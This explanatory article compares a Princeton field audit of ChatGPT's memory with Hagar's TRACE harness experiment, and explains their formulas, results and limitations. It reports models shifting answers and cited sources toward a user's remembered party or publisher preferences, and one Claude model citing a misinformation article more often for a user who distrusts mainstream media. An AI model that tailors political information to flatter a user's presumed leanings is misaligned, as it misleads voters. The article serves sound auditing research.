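The repeated answers let the researchers subtract run-to-run variation, as Hannák and colleagues had done with identical control accounts:

memory effect = (average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer) − (gap between two memory-off answers)

Suppose the judges rate one user's memory-off answers −1 and 0, and both memory-on answers +1. The four possible on-off pairs differ by 2, 2, 1 and 1 points, an average of 1.5. Subtracting the 1-point difference between the two memory-off answers gives a memory effect of 0.5. Four answers to one user are weak evidence, but the random differences tend to average out over many users and questions.

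The researchers' diagram of the design shows a slightly different calculation, which subtracts the average gap between answers given in the same setting, whether memory is on or off. In the example, the two memory-on answers are identical, so that average is 0.5 and the effect doubles to 1.0. The choice of formula matters most if memory changes how random the answers are. If memory only added randomness, the first formula would count all of the added gap as an effect of memory.

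Neither formula shows which way the answers moved. For that, the researchers compared the direction of the change with the participant's party, which amounts to

shift toward own side = d × (average slant with memory on − average slant with memory off)

where d is 1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat. A positive result means that memory moved the answers toward the user's party.

### Small average shifts

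Memory-on and memory-off answers differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two memory-off answers did (p < 0.001), or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05). Slant changed most on questions about the news.

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is roughly 0.08 points. That average could result from one answer in twelve moving by a full point while the rest stayed the same, or from every answer moving very slightly. These possibilities have different implications for voters. The researchers' two published examples show that individual answers can move a lot. For a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 without memory to −3 with it. Reporting how many answers moved by at least one point with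 memory on, and how many moved that much between two runs with memory off, would show whether such cases are common.

In the other example, the answer moved toward the user's party but became less partisan. A Republican in Ohio whose main concern was prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for. On the judges' scale, the answer went from −1.5 with memory off to 0, which is neutral, with memory on. The researchers summarize their first result as personalized answers containing more partisan slant, but the figure of 0.12 measures how much the slant differs between the two settings. To show that memory increases slant, they would need to compare how far the answers in each setting are from zero.

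ChatGPT almost never told people whom to vote for. The judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. Both had used memory, but that is weak evidence that memory makes recommendations more likely. If half of the answers used memory, two recommendations unrelated to memory would both fall in that half about one time in four. The low rate applies only to the questions as the extension sent them. NPR's testers got lists of candidates from most chatbots by pressing them after they refused.

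### Judges, volunteers and preliminary results

Having the same judges rate all four answers removes some errors. If a judge rates everything half a point too far toward the Democrats, the error cancels when the researchers subtract one rating from another. An error that affects only personalized answers does not cancel. For example, a judge might rate an answer as more Republican because it mentions the user's job on a farm, even if its political content is the same. Such details could also reveal which answers had used memory. Using judges from two companies helps if only one model misjudges slant in a particular way, but not if both do.

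Human ratings would be a useful check, especially since OpenAI's judge of stereotypes performed well on gender but poorly on some ethnic groups. But people may also disagree about effects this small. When Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade conversations for flattery, reinforcement of delusions and similar behavior, their ratings of individual turns correlated at only 0.41. Each agreed more closely with the LLM judge than with the other assistant.

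The participants were not a random sample of ChatGPT users. They lived in five states and were willing to let an extension use their accounts. Each person serves as their own control, so this does not undermine the comparison between memory on and off. But it makes 0.10 a less reliable estimate for Americans in general, since people with more political conversations in their history might see larger shifts. Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it. If they mostly hid personal details, the personalized answers would have lost more text, and the measured effect might be too small.

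The researchers note that even with memory off, a model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of memory, not of all the personal information available to ChatGPT.

The researchers call these analyses preliminary and warn that the numbers may change as they refine the method and data. They published quickly because of the election and plan a fuller report with further experiments. A repost on Princeton's CITP Blog on November 18, 2026, gives the same figures and warning. The directional result in particular could lose significance with modest changes to the analysis.

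### Rebuilding the system around the model

The Princeton researchers could switch memory off but could not see what was in it. Hagar (2026) avoided this problem in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* by building the system under test. The paper introduces TRACE, a software package for experiments on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. A harness is the software that supplies an agent's instructions, tools and memory, and carries out the actions it requests. Companies keep much of their harnesses hidden, but TRACE uses Pi, an open-source harness whose instructions and tool descriptions anyone can read.

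A researcher describes a complete baseline system, then a set of conditions that each change one part of it. TRACE runs every condition repeatedly and in random order, so that an unannounced update to a model is less likely to affect one condition more than another. It logs every tool use and the exact text sent to the model at each step. It also stops Pi from loading other files on the researcher's computer, which could influence the results.

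TRACE has four separate memory settings: what the memory contains, which memories the system retrieves, how it words them, and where it places them. A commercial chatbot could distort an answer at any of these points, and an outside auditor would see only the answer.

Hagar used TRACE to test whether memories change which sources an agent cites. Hagar's five questions came from the LLM Election Observatory, an MIT dashboard that tracks chatbots' answers about the midterms (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). The Princeton researchers had named this project as an example of audits that ignore how people use chatbots.

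For each question, Hagar prepared ten articles, with three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that made a false claim or promoted a conspiracy theory. The agent's search tool returned these ten articles for every query, and the agent could open a saved copy of each. Just before the question, a hidden message gave the agent one remembered sentence about the user, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar tested nine such memories and a control condition without one.

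Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each of the five questions ten times in each of the ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials. Hagar shuffled the articles between repetitions but used the same order across conditions, so every trial with a memory was matched with a trial without one that had the same model, question and order of articles. To test for significance, Hagar randomly swapped the labels "memory" and "no memory" within these pairs 100,000 times and checked how often the average difference was as large as the observed one.

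### What one remembered sentence changed

Most of the results concern the first three articles that an answer cited. Their partisan balance is

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles counted

so an answer that cites two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning one has a balance of −1/3.

| Remembered about the user | Outcome | Change from no memory | 95% confidence interval |
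|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | That publisher in the first three citations | +33 points | 29 to 38 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Same | +33 points | 28 to 37 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Same | +39 points | 34 to 44 |
| Is a Republican | Balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| Is a Democrat | Balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
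| Distrusts mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

The publisher preferences had by far the clearest effect. Without a memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so a preference mostly moved the favored publisher up the list. The GPT models cited about three, so a preference often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out. With GPT-6 Luna, for example, the share of answers with the right-leaning publisher among the first three citations rose from 8 to 58 percent.

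The Republican memory had about the same effect as replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in every five answers, since each replacement changes the balance of an answer's three citations by 2/3. Without a memory, all six models cited more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, which may be why the Democratic memory had less effect. Memories that the user was a college professor (an occupation associated with Democrats) or a real estate broker (one associated with Republicans) had no significant effect.

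One memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk," was a placebo. It had no detectable effect on any outcome when averaged across the models, so the other changes probably came from the memories' content rather than the mere presence of a memory. The placebo sometimes appeared to have an effect in individual models. For example, it moved Opus 5.5's balance to the right by 0.133, compared with 0.173 for the media distrust memory. With five outcomes and six models, one or two such results would be expected by chance, so small effects in a single model are weak evidence.

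### An increase that came mostly from one model

The 6.3-point rise in citations of misinformation is an average of very different results:

| Model | Without memory | With media distrust memory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% | +30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% | −6 |
| Three GPT models | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Only the change for Opus 5.5 was statistically significant on its own. Hagar reanalyzed the data with a statistical model designed for yes-or-no outcomes and estimated a change of 6.5 points for the three Claude models, with an interval from −1.1 to 13.8. The estimate for all six models was 0.6 points. There is good evidence that this memory affected Opus, but only weak evidence that it affects language models in general.

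These citations also do not show that the answers misled anyone. Hagar counted an article even if the answer cited it to criticize it, and the extra citations almost never appeared among an answer's first three citations. Recording whether each answer endorsed, rejected or merely mentioned the false claim, as *Stochastic lies* did, could settle how serious the increase was.

The memory described a user who did not trust the mainstream media and was "developing a theory about potential issues with the integrity" of the election. An agent might cite an article alleging fraud because the user distrusts other sources, or because the article is relevant to the theory. Testing these two details separately would show which one mattered, and TRACE makes that easy.

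### Realism against control

| | Princeton field audit | TRACE experiment |
|---|---|---|
| System | ChatGPT in people's own accounts | Six models in an open harness |
| Memory | Whatever ChatGPT had stored, on or off | One sentence written by the researcher |
| Sources available | Those ChatGPT found | The same ten articles every time |
| Main outcome | Slant of the answer | Sources cited |
| Cause it can identify | Memory as a whole | The content of one memory |
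| Main gap | What the memories contained | Whether a real product behaves the same way |

The studies' different findings about sources may reflect their designs. The Princeton researchers found no substantial differences in the sources that ChatGPT used with memory on and off. A Nieman Lab item with the same title as their post (Tameez, 2026) quotes only slight differences in the answers. Those with memory cited government websites a little less often and were 3 percent shorter. Hagar found changes of more than 30 points, but with agents that had a single memory naming a publisher, which was always in the search results. If 2 percent of real users had such a memory and it raised citations of their favorite publisher by 35 points, the average change across all users would be 0.7 points, too small to detect with 160 people.

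Fixing the search results also excludes one way memory could affect an answer. A chatbot might add a remembered interest to its search query and find different articles, but in TRACE the agent would still get the same ten. Hagar's results therefore describe how agents choose among sources, and memory could have a larger or smaller effect in a live product.

In the field audit, the researchers controlled whether memory was on but not what it contained. Democrats and Republicans may also differ in their jobs, hobbies and previous questions. The audit can therefore show that memory moved answers toward the user's party, but not whether ChatGPT inferred the party or reacted to something associated with it. Hagar, by contrast, assigned the memories, so their wording is the only systematic difference between conditions.

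Some researchers have tested real products with invented users, much like in a sock puppet audit. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy risks, planted memories in artificial accounts on five commercial products. The researchers used the web interfaces because the APIs had no long-term memory. They logged in by hand and used software to type the prompts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to test the effect of political leanings. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models simulated users who revealed their ideology only indirectly, and ChatGPT and Grok adjusted their answers to it.

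These designs let the auditor control the user's history without altering the product, but an invented history may not resemble a real one. Wang, Ho and Koyejo found that simulated users with written profiles often received more varied recommendations than real users did. They suggest calibrating the simulations with data from real accounts.

### What each design could borrow

With participants' permission, the Princeton researchers could store a political fact in some accounts and a harmless one in others as a placebo, choosing at random, and delete both afterward. This would show whether a particular memory changes answers in the real product, where ChatGPT has also stored other information. The audit would need safeguards, since participants read the answers and might be about to vote. The researchers could also ask participants to share their saved memories and check whether answers shifted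 more in accounts with more political content.

Hagar's experiment would benefit most from realistic memories. The paper acknowledges that its one-sentence memories are much simpler than those that build up over many conversations. Donated collections like Garimella's could supply sets of about 16 real memories, edited to protect the donors. A researcher could then add one political sentence to each set. If that sentence had less effect among other memories, the original effect of 33 to 39 points would be closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. Judging the slant of the answers as well as their sources would make the results comparable with those from Princeton.

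Running the same questions in both settings would also test how well the harness represents the product. Harvey and colleagues advise auditors who copy a chatbot to measure how closely the copy matches the original. They warn that a copy is unlikely to be faithful if the auditors do not know the underlying model and the hidden instructions. Hagar does not claim to reproduce any commercial product, so the experiment would still be valid if the match were poor, but its results would apply to similarly built agents and not to ChatGPT.

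With agents, both kinds of auditor can measure more than the text of an answer. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), Entezami and Endres studied 20 people who used ChatGPT to develop software, and found that personalization influenced what ChatGPT produced. Fifteen knew that ChatGPT could share information between conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Participants tended to prefer memory limited to a project over memory about themselves. In a long task, an early choice based on a remembered detail can affect every later step, and Hagar proposes using TRACE to follow such effects. A field audit would capture the finished program but not the step at which memory changed it.

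Auditors need help from the companies to close the gap between the two designs. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI admits users cannot see everything in ChatGPT's memory. Even a willing participant therefore cannot donate all of it. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to give researchers anonymized or realistic synthetic profiles and to explain how personalization works. With both, an auditor could load a typical user's history into an open harness and change one memory at a time.
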